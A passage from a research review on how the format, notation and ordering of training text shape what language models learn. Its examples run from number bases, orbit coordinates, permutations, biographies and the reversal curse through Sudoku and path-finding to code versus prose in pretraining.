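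The base also affected which errors the models made. The right answer is always odd, and in an even base the last digit shows whether a number is odd. Models in even bases learned this, and fewer than 1% of their answers were even. In base 27, where no single digit shows whether a number is odd, a quarter of the answers were even. When models in even bases stopped halving too soon, they usually gave an odd number close to the even number their calculation implied.

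The base determined which facts a model learned first about greatest common divisors. Models learned the Collatz step in the same order in every base, but the base determined how far they got, probably because the step depends on the number's binary ending, which is easier to find in bases with many factors of two. Binary scored slightly lower than base 24, between 95% and 99%, possibly because binary numbers are much longer. Both studies used the same base for input and output. Using different bases would show whether the benefit comes from reading the number or from writing the answer.

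### Coordinates and Newton's law

In the addition experiment, each whole number is a single token, so the tokens don't show how 632 and 633 are related, and the model has to learn this from examples. The same problem arises when researchers turn positions in space into tokens, and it became the subject of a dispute about whether a transformer can learn physics from planetary orbits.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. The model predicted the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect.

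The model nevertheless did poorly on the inductive bias probe, which tests how a model generalizes after fine-tuning on small new tasks. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the gravitational force on each planet, then searched for a formula that described its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. For five samples of solar systems, the search produced five different formulas, none of which made physical sense. In one of them, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of one mass and did not depend on the distance. The search did recover Newton's law from the predictions of a model that had the true masses, positions and velocities as input.

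Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the format was part of the cause. Every token starts training with a random vector, so the vectors of two neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than those of two bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The model has to learn from the data which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues fitted a linear map from each bin's vector in the published model to the bin's true coordinate, and got an R² of about 0.86. The model had learned roughly where the bins were, but the fine detail was poor. Under this map, a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds of points.

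To find out what such a map depends on, they trained small transformers on a simpler problem, points moving back and forth along a line. Let $D$ be the number of training tokens and $V$ the number of bins. The error in the map followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52 \, D^{-1.15} \, V^{1.33}$$

More data improves the map and more bins make it worse. Doubling the number of bins multiplies the error by $2^{1.33}$, or about 2.5. Making up for this with more data requires $D$ to grow by a factor of

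$$2^{1.33/1.15} \approx 2.2$$

so the data has to grow slightly faster than the number of bins.

Liu and colleagues fitted the formula to models with 64 to 1,024 bins and at most about 100,000 training tokens, and it can't be extended to the original model. With the 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens that Vafa and colleagues used, it would give an error of about one ten-millionth, whereas the actual error was 0.14. Larger experiments by Liu and colleagues also suggest that the formula fails at larger scales, since the benefit of more data shrank markedly with 7,000 bins and up to 100 million tokens. Reducing the number of bins to 128 still produced a much better map. But too few bins make the predictions coarse, so an intermediate number is best for prediction, and that number rises with the amount of data.

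The poor map may matter less than Liu and colleagues suggest. They call it a deal breaker because the law of gravity depends on distance, and a model can't compute distances without positions. But their 0.86 measures only a linear map from the token vectors, before any layer has processed them. The same model predicted positions almost perfectly, so it must have contained accurate information about them in some form. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the map could be nonlinear.

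Another option is to give the model the coordinates as continuous values instead of bins. Vafa and colleagues found that this worked less well. Liu and colleagues attribute this to small errors that build up when the model predicts a long path from its own earlier predictions. Bins limit the build-up by restricting each prediction to a fixed set of values. When Liu and colleagues added random noise to the input positions during training, the models learned to handle such errors. Continuous coordinates then gave better predictions than bins for every amount of training data, but without the noise they did worse than bins on the larger datasets.

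Even with better coordinates, the model did not learn Newton's law. When it could see 100 earlier positions, it represented the shape of the orbit almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998 for quantities such as the length and width of the ellipse. It represented the force less accurately, with an R² of about 0.9. When Liu and colleagues limited the model to the last two positions, R² rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse. Two positions are enough to calculate the next one from Newton's laws, but too few to fit an ellipse reliably. This restriction made long-range predictions less accurate, and it changed the model's attention rather than the format.

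Liu and colleagues also used different data and tested their models with linear probes instead of fine-tuning. Their simulations had one planet, a fixed sun and the same gravitational strength throughout, so the force depended only on the planet's position, whereas in the original data the masses varied too. They make a good case that thousands of unrelated tokens are a poor way to write coordinates, but they don't show that a model trained on a different format would have passed the original test.

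### One permutation in several notations

A permutation is a rearrangement of a list. Mathematicians have many notations for permutations, which all contain the same information but make different facts easy to see. *PermuFormer* (Kvinge, 2026) uses the example of a permutation that sends 1 to 3, 2 to 1, 3 to 2, 4 to 5 and 5 to 4. Here are four notations for it.

| Notation | Text | What is easy to read |
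|---|---|---|
| One-line | 3 1 2 5 4 | Where each number goes |
| Cycle | (1 3 2)(4 5) | Which numbers change places with each other |
| Lehmer code | 2 0 0 1 0 | How many smaller numbers come later in the one-line list |
| Coxeter expression | s₂ s₁ s₄ | A shortest series of swaps between neighbouring numbers |

The permutation's length, which is the number of pairs in the wrong order, is 3. In one-line notation, a reader has to compare pairs to find 3 before 1, 3 before 2, and 5 before 4. Adding up the digits of the Lehmer code or counting the swaps in the Coxeter expression gives the same answer.

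Changing the notation for a permutation keeps all the facts in the text but changes the computation needed to extract them. In the board-game experiments, Chawla and colleagues made a smaller change by only renaming the squares, while moving from UCI to FEN is a larger change because it alters which facts are in the text.

*Permutations as a testbed for studying the effect of input representations*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports that a model's performance with a given notation can depend strongly on the architecture and the number of examples. With enough examples, models learned most tasks in any notation. Toshniwal and colleagues similarly found that the benefit of piece letters disappeared with more games.

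Models that perform equally well can still work differently inside. Scullen, Kvinge and Jenne (2026), in *Probing the effect of data representation on transformer learning*, trained small transformers on several notations for the same permutations. They compared the models by using linear probes, computing similarity measures and switching off attention heads. One task was to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence, the largest set of numbers that appear in ascending order, not necessarily side by side. In 3 1 2 5 4 the answer is 3, for example with 1, 2 and 5. Models trained on different notations learned similar internal computations for this task.

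For other properties of permutations, the computations varied more, and some models used algorithms specific to their notation. Whether notation affects the computation therefore depends on the question the model has to answer. This is some of the most direct evidence that format can change a model's computation, because only the notation of the input differs, while the permutations and the answers stay the same.

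### One world and several tasks

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) instead varies the questions while keeping the world and its notation fixed. The world consists of 5,075 real cities, each with an arbitrary code. The training text contains questions and answers such as `dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769`, which gives the distance between two cities. Distance is one of seven tasks, and others concern angles, the areas of triangles, and whether two line segments cross. The text never gives a city's coordinates, but the answers depend on them.

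Models trained on a single task arranged the cities very differently depending on the task. Distance tasks produced long threads of cities, angle tasks produced a surface like a map, and questions about compass directions produced separate clusters. Linear probes could recover the coordinates in most cases, but the arrangements differed greatly along directions in the representation space that the probes did not use. CKA similarity also varied between training runs on the same task.

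When Park trained models on two or three tasks each, their representations became much more alike. The average CKA was about 0.85 in the later layers, even between models that had no tasks in common. In a model trained on all seven tasks, the main directions of variation in the activations showed a recognizable world map. Training on some tasks also helped models learn others. Models trained only to tell whether line segments cross never learned to do it, but every model learned it when Park added any other task.

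This supports one of Huh and colleagues' reasons to expect convergence, which is that fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few. However, all the models used the same city codes, and every task was about geometry. The experiment shows that varied questions can lead to a common representation when the notation is the same. Scullen and colleagues instead varied the notation while keeping the question the same, and the computations converged for only some questions.

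Sharing a map across tasks did not guarantee that the model could use new cities in all of them. Park added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic Ocean and fine-tuned the seven-task model on questions about them. After training on angle questions, the model could use the new cities in the other tasks to a considerable extent. After training on distance questions, it could use them only for distances. Although the model had learned all seven tasks together, the distance questions had evidently not led it to place the new cities on the map that its other tasks used.

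Kvinge's PermuFormer, a transformer with 75 million parameters, learned 306 tasks on permutations in six notations, including translation between the notations. It represented a permutation the same way across notations only for some tasks, where CKA between two notations was high. For others it kept features specific to the notation, so training on many tasks does not always remove the effects of notation. Both the task and the notation affected where in the network, and when during the answer, a linear probe could read a property.

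The output format mattered here too. Early versions of PermuFormer had trouble with some questions that have one-token answers, such as whether a permutation's length is odd or even, but did better on a harder conversion whose answer takes many tokens. So Kvinge added intermediate results to the training text for some tasks. To find the length, the model first writes out a shortest series of swaps, and the number of swaps is the answer. This gives the model several steps to compute the answer, much as writing a sum digit by digit does, and lets people check the intermediate result.

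## Experiments on the order and wording of training text

Rewording a text or rearranging its sentences keeps the facts the same but changes which words come before each fact. A left-to-right model learns to predict a fact only from the words before it, so these changes can affect what it learns. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied this effect with biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gives the person's birth date, birth city, university, main subject, employer and place of work in six sentences.

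They trained a transformer with 124 million parameters on all the biographies, then fine-tuned it to answer questions about half of the people, such as which city someone was born in. They tested it with the same questions about the other half.

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7 |
| One, with the sentences shuffled | 4.4 |
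| Five different wordings in the fixed order | 41 |
| One wording in five shuffled orders | 70 |
| Five different wordings, each shuffled | 96.6 |

All five versions contain the same facts. The model trained on one fixed biography per person memorized the text almost perfectly but could rarely answer a question about it. A model more than five times as large also failed after 1,350 passes through the same biographies.

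### Where a model stores a person's details

Allen-Zhu and Li then used probes to test how early in a biography the model's last layer contains each detail. The probes were linear apart from a small adjustment to the token embeddings. With one fixed biography per person, a probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probe was 99.9% accurate before the first of the six details, when the model had read little more than the person's name.

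The training loss explains the difference. In the fixed order, the employer always comes fifth, so the model can predict it from the name, birth date, city, university and subject together, but a question supplies only the name. Shuffling sometimes puts the employer first, so the model has to predict it from the name alone. In the fixed order, the birth date always comes straight after the name, and the model answered 33% of questions about it correctly, far more than for the other details.

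The results for the version with one shuffled biography per person fit this explanation well. Each detail comes first for about one person in six (17%), and probes applied just after the name identified the birth city in 19% of cases and the employer in 21%.

A second kind of probe used the model's activations on a text containing only the person's name. Across versions of the biographies, its accuracy closely followed the model's accuracy on questions. The wording therefore affected the model's representations as well as its answers, though this evidence is correlational.

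Rewording only some people's biographies can also improve accuracy on the others. Allen-Zhu and Li added biographies of 100,000 other people, with five shuffled wordings per person, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about these people. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, and the probes detected their details closer to their names. Adding general text instead did not have this effect. Mixing questions about half of the people into the original training also helped, giving 86.6% accuracy on the other half without any rewording. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapts the same biographies and also treats varied wording as necessary for knowledge that goes beyond memorization.

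Models that read in both directions can have a similar problem. Allen-Zhu and Li trained one to fill in missing words. It learned people's birth dates and fields of study well but learned details such as birth cities poorly, because it could predict "Bellevue" from the "WA" beside it without using the person's name.

### Facts learned in one direction

All these biographies give the name before the details, so training never requires a left-to-right model to predict a name from the details. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested the consequences by fine-tuning GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. They worded each fact in 30 ways but kept the name and the details in the same order.

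When the name came first in training, the model gave the right description for 50.0% of names but the right name for 0.0% of descriptions, and it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. When the description came first, it gave the right name 96.7% of the time and the right description 0.1% of the time. Models such as GPT-4 can reverse a fact that is in the prompt, so the failure is in recalling facts from training. Rewording the training text didn't help because the new versions never put the description before the name. Adding other facts in both orders didn't help either.

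Training on both orders does help. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on ordinary text and on the same text reversed, with names left intact. This greatly improved recall in the reverse direction. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found in controlled experiments that training on both orders made accuracy in the two directions nearly equal. It also found that the models understood inverse relations, so the order of the text caused the reversal failures.

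Left-to-right models may not need reversed text for every fact. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added a special kind of training data to the forward facts. A model with a billion parameters then succeeded on 50% of reversal tasks, up from almost none.

Large commercial models still show a gap between the two directions, although their training data probably states many facts in both orders. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The models did worse on reverse questions, which ask for the name or detail that comes first in the source text, than on direct questions, which ask for the one that comes second. Without reasoning first, leading models such as GPT-5 failed to recall 25–33% of the facts, although they could reproduce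 95–98% of them when given the preceding text from Wikipedia. When models reasoned before answering, they recalled many of the missing facts, with some of the largest gains on reverse questions.

The gap disappeared in multiple-choice tests. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have stored the facts but cannot always recall them. But the multiple-choice result doesn't show that the models can retrieve the facts in both directions, because a model given the possible answers can recall the fact for each one in the direction it learned. Reasoning may work in a similar way, if the model generates candidates and checks them.

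### One stored fact or two?

A model that answers correctly in both directions could have a single representation of the fact or have learned two separate associations. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) argues that fixes such as training on reversed text sidestep the problem, because the model still does not store the two directions as a single representation.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked for evidence inside the models. They fine-tuned Gemma 3, a left-to-right model, on texts that state each fact twice, first with some words blanked out and then in full. When the first statement omits the name, the model has to predict it in the second after already seeing the description in the first. Gemma 3's accuracy on reversed facts about invented celebrities rose from near zero to 45.0%. BERT, which reads in both directions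 and learns by filling in blanks, reached 86.4%. Both scores fell to zero when the training never blanked out the name, so the improvement depended on training the models to predict the name from the description.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the activations just before a model answers the forward question with those just before it answers the reverse question, and found them far apart. A linear probe on the differences between activations also could not distinguish a fact and its reverse from other pairs of facts. In Gemma it confused them with pairs of unrelated facts, and in BERT mainly with pairs of facts about the same person. These results suggest that the models store a fact and its reverse as separate entries, but they are not conclusive. The two questions have different answers, so some distance is expected even if the model uses a shared representation earlier. The distances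 and the probe results also conflict on which model groups facts by person more strongly.

*Masked diffusion models*, which generate text by filling in blanks in any order, are less prone to the reversal curse. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, point out that the usual explanation, practice at predicting each word from the words on both sides, is incomplete. Training on "A is B" teaches the model to fill in "___ is B", but the reverse question, "B is ___", has the blank after B.

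They analysed a model with one layer, where the score for the answer $A$ at a blank in position $i$ is

$$z_i(A) = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k} \, Y_{A,x_k}$$

Here $\alpha_{i,k}$ is the attention from the blank to the word $x_k$ at position $k$, and $Y_{A,B}$ measures how strongly the word $B$ supports the answer $A$. With the usual relative position encodings, moving a word changes $\alpha$ but not $Y$. Training on "___ is B" increases $Y_{A,B}$, and the model can use the same number to answer "B is ___", as long as the blank still attends to $B$.

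Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer diffusion and left-to-right models on pairs of letters in one order only. The diffusion model answered 34–56% of reversed questions correctly, depending on the length of the text, and the left-to-right model got none right. At the shortest length, the diffusion model's accuracy was 43.1% with the standard position encoding, 99.8% with an encoding that leaves the match between blank and word unchanged, and 11.5% with one that makes $Y$ depend on position. In LLaDA, a large diffusion model, fine-tuning on one order also made the reversed answers more probable, though by less than the forward ones.

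This is compatible with the finding of two separate entries. The number $Y_{A,B}$ works wherever the blank is, but only for recovering $A$ from $B$. Recovering $B$ from $A$ uses a different number, $Y_{B,A}$. The diffusion model learns both from the same sentence because it is trained to fill in either word. However, *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that some reversal failures remain in these models, and that editing a fact in one direction may not change the answer in the other.

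### Sudoku in the order a solver fills it

The order in which a puzzle's solution is written determines how much the model has to work out before each answer. In *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 42 million parameters on 1.8 million Sudoku puzzles. Each cell takes three tokens, for its row, column and value. The text gives the known cells first and then the solution, and the loss is computed only on the solution.

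| Order of the solution | Cells correct (%) | Whole puzzles correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about 52 | about 1 |
| Top left to bottom right | 58.6 | 7.2 |
| The order in which a solver fills the cells | 94.2 | 87.2 |

The value of the top-left empty cell may depend on many other empty cells, so a model that starts there has to solve much of the puzzle in its activations. The solver fills a cell only when its value follows from the values already on the board, and each new value makes others easier to find.

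The order of the training text mattered more than the order of answering. When Shah and colleagues used the solver to choose each next cell, the model trained on random orders still got only 54.6% of cells right. The model trained on the solver's order got 99.0% right with the same help, so most of the errors it made without help came from choosing a cell too early.

The solver's order also adds information to the text, because the row and column tokens show which cell can be solved next. The loss trains the model to predict these tokens. Setting their weight in the loss to zero would show how much of the gain comes from learning to choose cells.

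The effect was smaller for logic puzzles that involve using clues to match people to houses and drinks. The model trained on the fixed order solved 79.4% of them, compared with 91.2% for the solver's order and almost none for random order. Shah and colleagues suggest that the effect was smaller because many of the test puzzles were small.

They also tested whether the Sudoku model tracks which values are still possible in each empty cell. They prompted the model with a cell's row and column, took as many of its highest-ranked values as there were candidates in the solver's list, and compared the two sets. The abstract describes this as linear probing, but they did not train a probe on the activations. The overlap was 93% with 35 cells filled and 99% with 75. The model could identify the candidates even for cells it would not have filled next.

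This evidence covers only the model's outputs on puzzles it solved correctly. Much of the overlap could come from ruling out digits already in the same row, column or 3×3 block. Shah and colleagues report the overlap only for the model trained on the solver's order, so it doesn't show whether that order changed what the model represents.

They also observed that the model was more likely to overlook a cell when the clue came from its 3×3 block than from its row or column. This may be because the text gives each cell's row and column but not its block, which the model has to work out. Adding the block number would test this explanation, but they left that for later work.

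### Writing a path backwards

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task in which reversing the answer makes the difference between guessing and near-perfect accuracy. Several paths lead out from one starting point, and the model has to write the path to a given goal. The text lists the connections in random order, then the start and the goal:

`9 6 | 7 5 | 1 3 | 6 4 | 2 9 | 7 2 | 3 8 | 5 1 / 7 4 =`

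In this example, the path starts at 7 and ends at 4. The answer is `7 2 9 6 4` when written forwards and `4 6 9 2 7` when written backwards. The table shows how to find each number after the first.

| Number | Forwards | Backwards |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 2 or 5 could follow 7, and only tracing the path back from 4 shows that it is 2 | 6, from `6 4` |
| Third | 9, from `2 9` | 9, from `9 6` |
| Fourth | 6, from `9 6` | 2, from `2 9` |
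| Fifth | 4, from `6 4` | 7, from `7 2` |

Writing the path backwards takes one lookup per step, because only one connection leads into each number. To write it forwards, the model must trace the whole chain from 4 to 6 to 9 to 2 before it can choose 2 over 5 as the first step. The later steps are easy in training because the text already contains the correct earlier numbers. The model can predict 9 by finding the connection that starts with 2, without knowing where the path is going. It soon learns this shortcut, and the only remaining loss comes from the choice between 2 and 5.

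That choice is hard to learn because one wrong lookup anywhere in the chain makes the model's answer no better than a guess. If the chain had four steps and the model could try any of ten operations at each one, only one of the 10,000 combinations would reduce the loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan show that the time needed to learn the choice grows exponentially with the number of steps, under assumptions that rule out several easier cases, such as a model that already has the relevant skill from earlier training.

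They trained models on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. With paths of five numbers, including the start, a small transformer trained from scratch had the following accuracy.

| Paths to choose from | Answer forwards (%) | Answer backwards (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.8 | 99.7 |
| 5 | 19.1 | 100 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 99.8 |

The forward scores are about what a model would get by picking a path at random. With 20 paths, the small transformer failed in both orders, but a pretrained GPT-2 Large scored 3.5% forwards and 99.9% backwards. Mamba, a state-space model, showed the same contrast with up to ten paths, so the problem is not specific to transformers.

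Other tests support the explanation. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the models a randomly chosen first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, even when it led away from the goal. They also trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first step, and it could still only guess, so the later steps had not interfered with learning the first one. The shortcut had instead prevented the models from using the later steps to learn it.

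The forward order can work if the training prevents the shortcut. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the earlier numbers of the answer in the input with a dummy symbol, but kept the targets and their order the same. GPT-2 Large then solved 99.9% of the graphs with two paths and 99.0% of those with five. It learned the later numbers first, as it would if it was working back from the goal. But it failed on paths of 20 numbers, and models trained from scratch failed on all but the simplest graphs.

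A model that writes out its reasoning could trace the path backwards before giving a forward answer, so the order of its final answer may matter less. All these results concern accuracy. Bachmann and Nagarajan infer that the models trained with the dummy symbol compute and store the whole path before writing its first step. Probing for the later numbers at that position, and then changing them, would test this directly.

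## Code compared with prose in pretraining

Language models learn from large amounts of both prose and program code, and many situations can be written as either. Here is one with two boxes, first in English:

> Box 1 contains the key. Box 2 contains the coin and the ring. Move the coin from Box 2 to Box 1. Then take out the key.

Here is the same situation in Python, where `-` removes an item from a set and `|` adds one:

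```
box_1 = {"key"}
box_2 = {"coin", "ring"}
box_2 = box_2 - {"coin"}
box_1 = box_1 | {"coin"}
box_1 = box_1 - {"key"}
```

The Python version leaves less for the reader to work out. Every line names the box it changes, whereas "take out the key" requires the reader to remember where the key is. The lines run from top to bottom unless a loop, condition or function call changes the order, while prose can mention events in any order, as in "before removing the key, she moved the coin". Code also has scope rules, so a variable created inside a Python function normally exists only there, and indentation marks where the function ends. English has no such rule for how long "the box" means Box 1.

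Code is less explicit about current values. The first two lines give the contents of the boxes, but the last three give only changes, so the reader has to work out that `box_1` ends up with the coin. In this respect, ordinary code is like a move list. It comes closer to a state encoding if the text also records the variables' values after each line.

### Tracking objects in boxes

*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) tested whether training on code helps models keep track of changing situations described in English. A model reads what is in seven boxes, then up to 12 operations that change their contents, and has to state what each box contains at the end. Training on code might help because a model that loses track of a variable will often predict the next lines of a program badly. In terms of Dalla Riva's theorem, confusing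 two states may add more to the loss on code than on prose, though nobody has measured this.

Kim and colleagues compared five pairs of models. In each pair, the second model is the first one with additional training on code. The table shows the percentage of boxes each model got right before and after the code training, grouped by the number of operations that affected the box.

| Models | No changes | One | Two | Three |
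|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Code Llama, 7 billion parameters | 65.5 → 90.9 | 5.0 → 13.7 | 7.9 → 12.3 | 4.3 → 8.0 |
| Llama 2 and Code Llama, 13 billion | 77.1 → 95.7 | 25.2 → 60.8 | 16.0 → 32.9 | 12.8 → 25.4 |
| Llama 2 and Code Llama, 70 billion | 99.0 → 99.4 | 71.9 → 76.6 | 43.7 → 54.2 | 31.2 → 47.3 |
| DeepSeek and DeepSeek-Coder, 7 billion | 71.8 → 97.2 | 8.4 → 57.5 | 7.3 → 33.6 | 4.6 → 24.0 |
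| Gemma and CodeGemma, 8 billion | 95.8 → 91.3 | 45.8 → 53.8 | 14.0 → 21.7 | 8.6 → 13.7 |
| Guessing among objects mentioned with the box | 41.1 | 17.9 | 12.7 | 11.9 |

All the code models did better on boxes that had changed, though the smallest Code Llama still did worse than guessing. DeepSeek-Coder, which gained the most, had also received the most additional training, about 2 trillion tokens compared with 500 billion for Code Llama.

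Some of the gain may come from following the prompt better rather than from tracking. DeepSeek-Coder also improved greatly on boxes that never changed, where the model only has to copy the first description. The format of the answer also affects the scores. When Kim and colleagues forced the largest Llama 2 model to follow the required sentence pattern, its overall accuracy rose from 55% to 62%, and they applied the same constraint to every model.

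The 70-billion-parameter pair gives the best evidence that code training improves tracking. Both models were almost perfect on unchanged boxes, and the code model's advantage grew from 5 points after one change to 16 after three.

Additional training on mathematics, another highly structured kind of text, helped much less. Llemma, which is Code Llama with further training on mathematics, scored 47.9% on changed boxes at 34 billion parameters, compared with 45.5% for Code Llama. A version of Mistral trained on mathematics problems scored 34.4% after one change, compared with 50.3% for the original Mistral. But the Mistral version's mathematics data was only about a hundredth the size of Code Llama's code data, and the models trained on more mathematics had already trained on code. These results therefore can't show whether code helps more than an equal amount of mathematics.

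These models are now old. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger and newer models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, kept acceptable accuracy over more updates, especially when they wrote out their reasoning. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts tracking problems by the kind of assignment a program would need. The easiest level allows only variables that never change, the next allows reassignment, and the third allows new values that depend on old ones, as in `a, b = b, a`. No model in its tests, including closed frontier models, reliably solved the third level.

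Kim and colleagues measured only the models' answers. According to *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), earlier research on the internal mechanisms of pretrained models focused on how models link an object to its box and did not examine how they update that link when the object moves.

### Replacing prose with code, and adding code to prose

A code model made by continuing to train an existing model has seen more text than the original, so some of its advantage could come from the extra training rather than from the code. In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) avoided this problem by training models with 374 million parameters from scratch, using five random seeds for each mixture of code and prose.

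Petty and colleagues trained models on two sets of mixtures. In the first, they kept the total at 132 billion tokens and replaced between 0 and 90% of the prose with code, which tests whether code is more useful than the prose it replaces. In the second, they trained every model on 132 billion tokens of prose plus up to the same amount of code, and compared it with a model trained on the same total number of tokens, all prose. This tests whether code does harm even when no prose is removed.

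They then fine-tuned the models to convert English sentences into formulas. For example, "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" becomes `eat(agent = hedgehog, theme = *cake(nmod.on = *bed))`. The test sentences combined familiar words and structures in new ways. On the sentences with new structures, the fitted trend in accuracy rose 14.7 percentage points from no code to all code when code replaced prose, and 16.5 points when code was added to the prose.

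Models trained on more code became better at working out which noun fills which role. Petty and colleagues checked whether the models had merely learned to close their brackets, and found that training on more code generally did not make them produce balanced brackets more often.

In a similar test with English sentences as the answers, models had to turn active sentences into passive ones, again with new combinations of familiar parts. More code lowered accuracy in both sets of mixtures. The benefit of code therefore depended on the format of the output.

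Code also improved multiple-choice arithmetic, particularly with longer numbers. When code replaced prose, this benefit peaked at 40–50% code. Code lowered scores on general knowledge, on finding the shared meaning of word parts, and on understanding indirect answers to questions. These scores fell even when the amount of prose stayed the same, so training on less prose was not the only cause. Across a larger set of multiple-choice tasks, replacing prose with code made performance more variable and raised the gains on the tasks that benefited most, but the average effect was not statistically significant.

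*To Code, or Not to Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trade-off in models with 470 million parameters, each trained on 200 billion tokens. Compared with a model trained only on prose, one trained on 25% code scored 3.4% higher on reasoning in natural language and 3.4% lower on questions about the world. At 75% code, the world-knowledge score was 31% lower. A model trained only on code scored 18.3% lower on reasoning and could hardly answer the knowledge questions.

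The order of training mattered too. A model trained on 200 billion tokens of code and then 200 billion tokens of mostly prose scored 8.8% higher on reasoning than a model trained on 400 billion tokens of prose. A model trained on equal parts of code and prose throughout scored only 3.2% higher than the prose-only model, although its training data included almost as much code. The format of the code was the same in both cases, so a single figure for the effect of code can be misleading.

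None of these comparisons isolates format, because the code and prose were about different things. Web pages contain facts about history and animals that are rare in GitHub repositories, which probably explains much of the drop in performance on knowledge questions. Code also repeats names exactly and has to follow strict syntax rules, and programmers often use tools to find their mistakes.

The quality of the data can have a large effect even when the format is still code. Aryabumi and colleagues replaced 10% of the tokens in an all-code dataset with formally verified synthetic Python problems, and reasoning in natural language improved by 9%. Petty and colleagues add that code and prose overlap, since programs contain English comments and web pages contain some code.

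### Rewriting the same programs

*On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) comes closest of any study to isolating format. Waheed, Wu and colleagues took 120,000 programming problems with solutions in ten languages and rewrote the solutions in many ways while keeping the problems the same. They then fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on each version and tested them on language, mathematics and code.

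One of the programs removes the vowels from a string and puts a full stop before each consonant. The table shows fragments from different versions of this program.

| Version | Fragment |
|---|---|
| Original Python | `if char not in vowels:` |
| Variables renamed | `if var_4 not in var_2:` |
| Pseudocode | `IF not vowel THEN append '.'+lowercase` |
| Flowchart | `{Vowel?} → [Append '.'+lower]` |
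| Invented language | `glorf add '.' ⊕ lower(chr)` |
| Numbered steps in prose | Append '.' before consonants and convert to lowercase |

The numbered prose steps generally gave the worst results. Pseudocode and flowcharts often matched or beat real code, except when the test was to write code. Both use fewer tokens than real code, so the benefit does not depend on the full syntax of a programming language. Something about the layout of code seems to help, since the numbered steps keep the same logic and order but lose the visible branches and nesting.

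Changes to structure usually did more harm than changes to names, keywords or comments, especially in mathematics and code. Even solutions with absurd or misleading comments remained useful for training. But the structural group includes pseudocode and flowcharts, which often did no harm. Its poor average probably comes mostly from other changes, such as removing all the whitespace. In Python, this removes the indentation that determines which lines belong to a loop or condition.

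The programming language had a smaller effect. Python often gave the best results on language tasks, while Java and Rust were among the best for mathematics. Waheed and colleagues suggest that the more detailed structure of lower-level languages helps with mathematics. Python's advantage on language tasks may come from its resemblance to English.

This design removes most of the difference in subject matter, but some other differences remain. GPT-4o-mini wrote the original solutions as well as the pseudocode, flowcharts and prose steps. A rewrite that keeps the purpose of a program can still lose details. For example, GPT-4o-mini's instructions for pseudocode were to leave out type declarations and library calls. GPT-4o-mini also graded the code that the fine-tuned models wrote. These models had already been trained on large amounts of code and prose, so a format that is common on the web,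 such as pseudocode, could do better than an invented language because it was familiar.

Changing only the prompt is a simpler way to hold the training data fixed. *Code Prompting Elicits Conditional Reasoning Abilities in Text+Code LLMs* (2024) did this and found that the same models tracked variables much better when text prompts were turned into code. Like the studies of fine-tuning and pretraining mixtures, the paper measured only what models could answer.

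### Program states that never appear in the text

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a model with 350 million parameters on programs in Karel, a teaching language. Karel commands move a robot forward on a grid, turn it left or right, and make it put down or pick up markers.

Each training text begins with five pairs of 8×8 grids, one token per square, that encode the state of the world before and after a program runs. The program follows as a list of moves, and the text never shows the intermediate states. After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

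Jin and Rinard saved the model's activations as it wrote each command and trained probes to predict from them the direction the robot faced, its position relative to the starting square, and whether it faced an obstacle. By the end of training, a linear probe averaged 63.2% accuracy across the three, and a two-layer probe averaged 82.3%. In the second half of training, probe accuracy and the share of correct programs rose closely together.

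As in chess, the probes might have computed the state themselves, using the starting grids and a list of the commands so far. To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the same activations but changed what the commands meant. One version swapped left and right, and another reassigned every command, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward, for example. They then trained new probes to predict where the robot would have gone under the new meanings. If the activations held only a list of commands, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the old ones.

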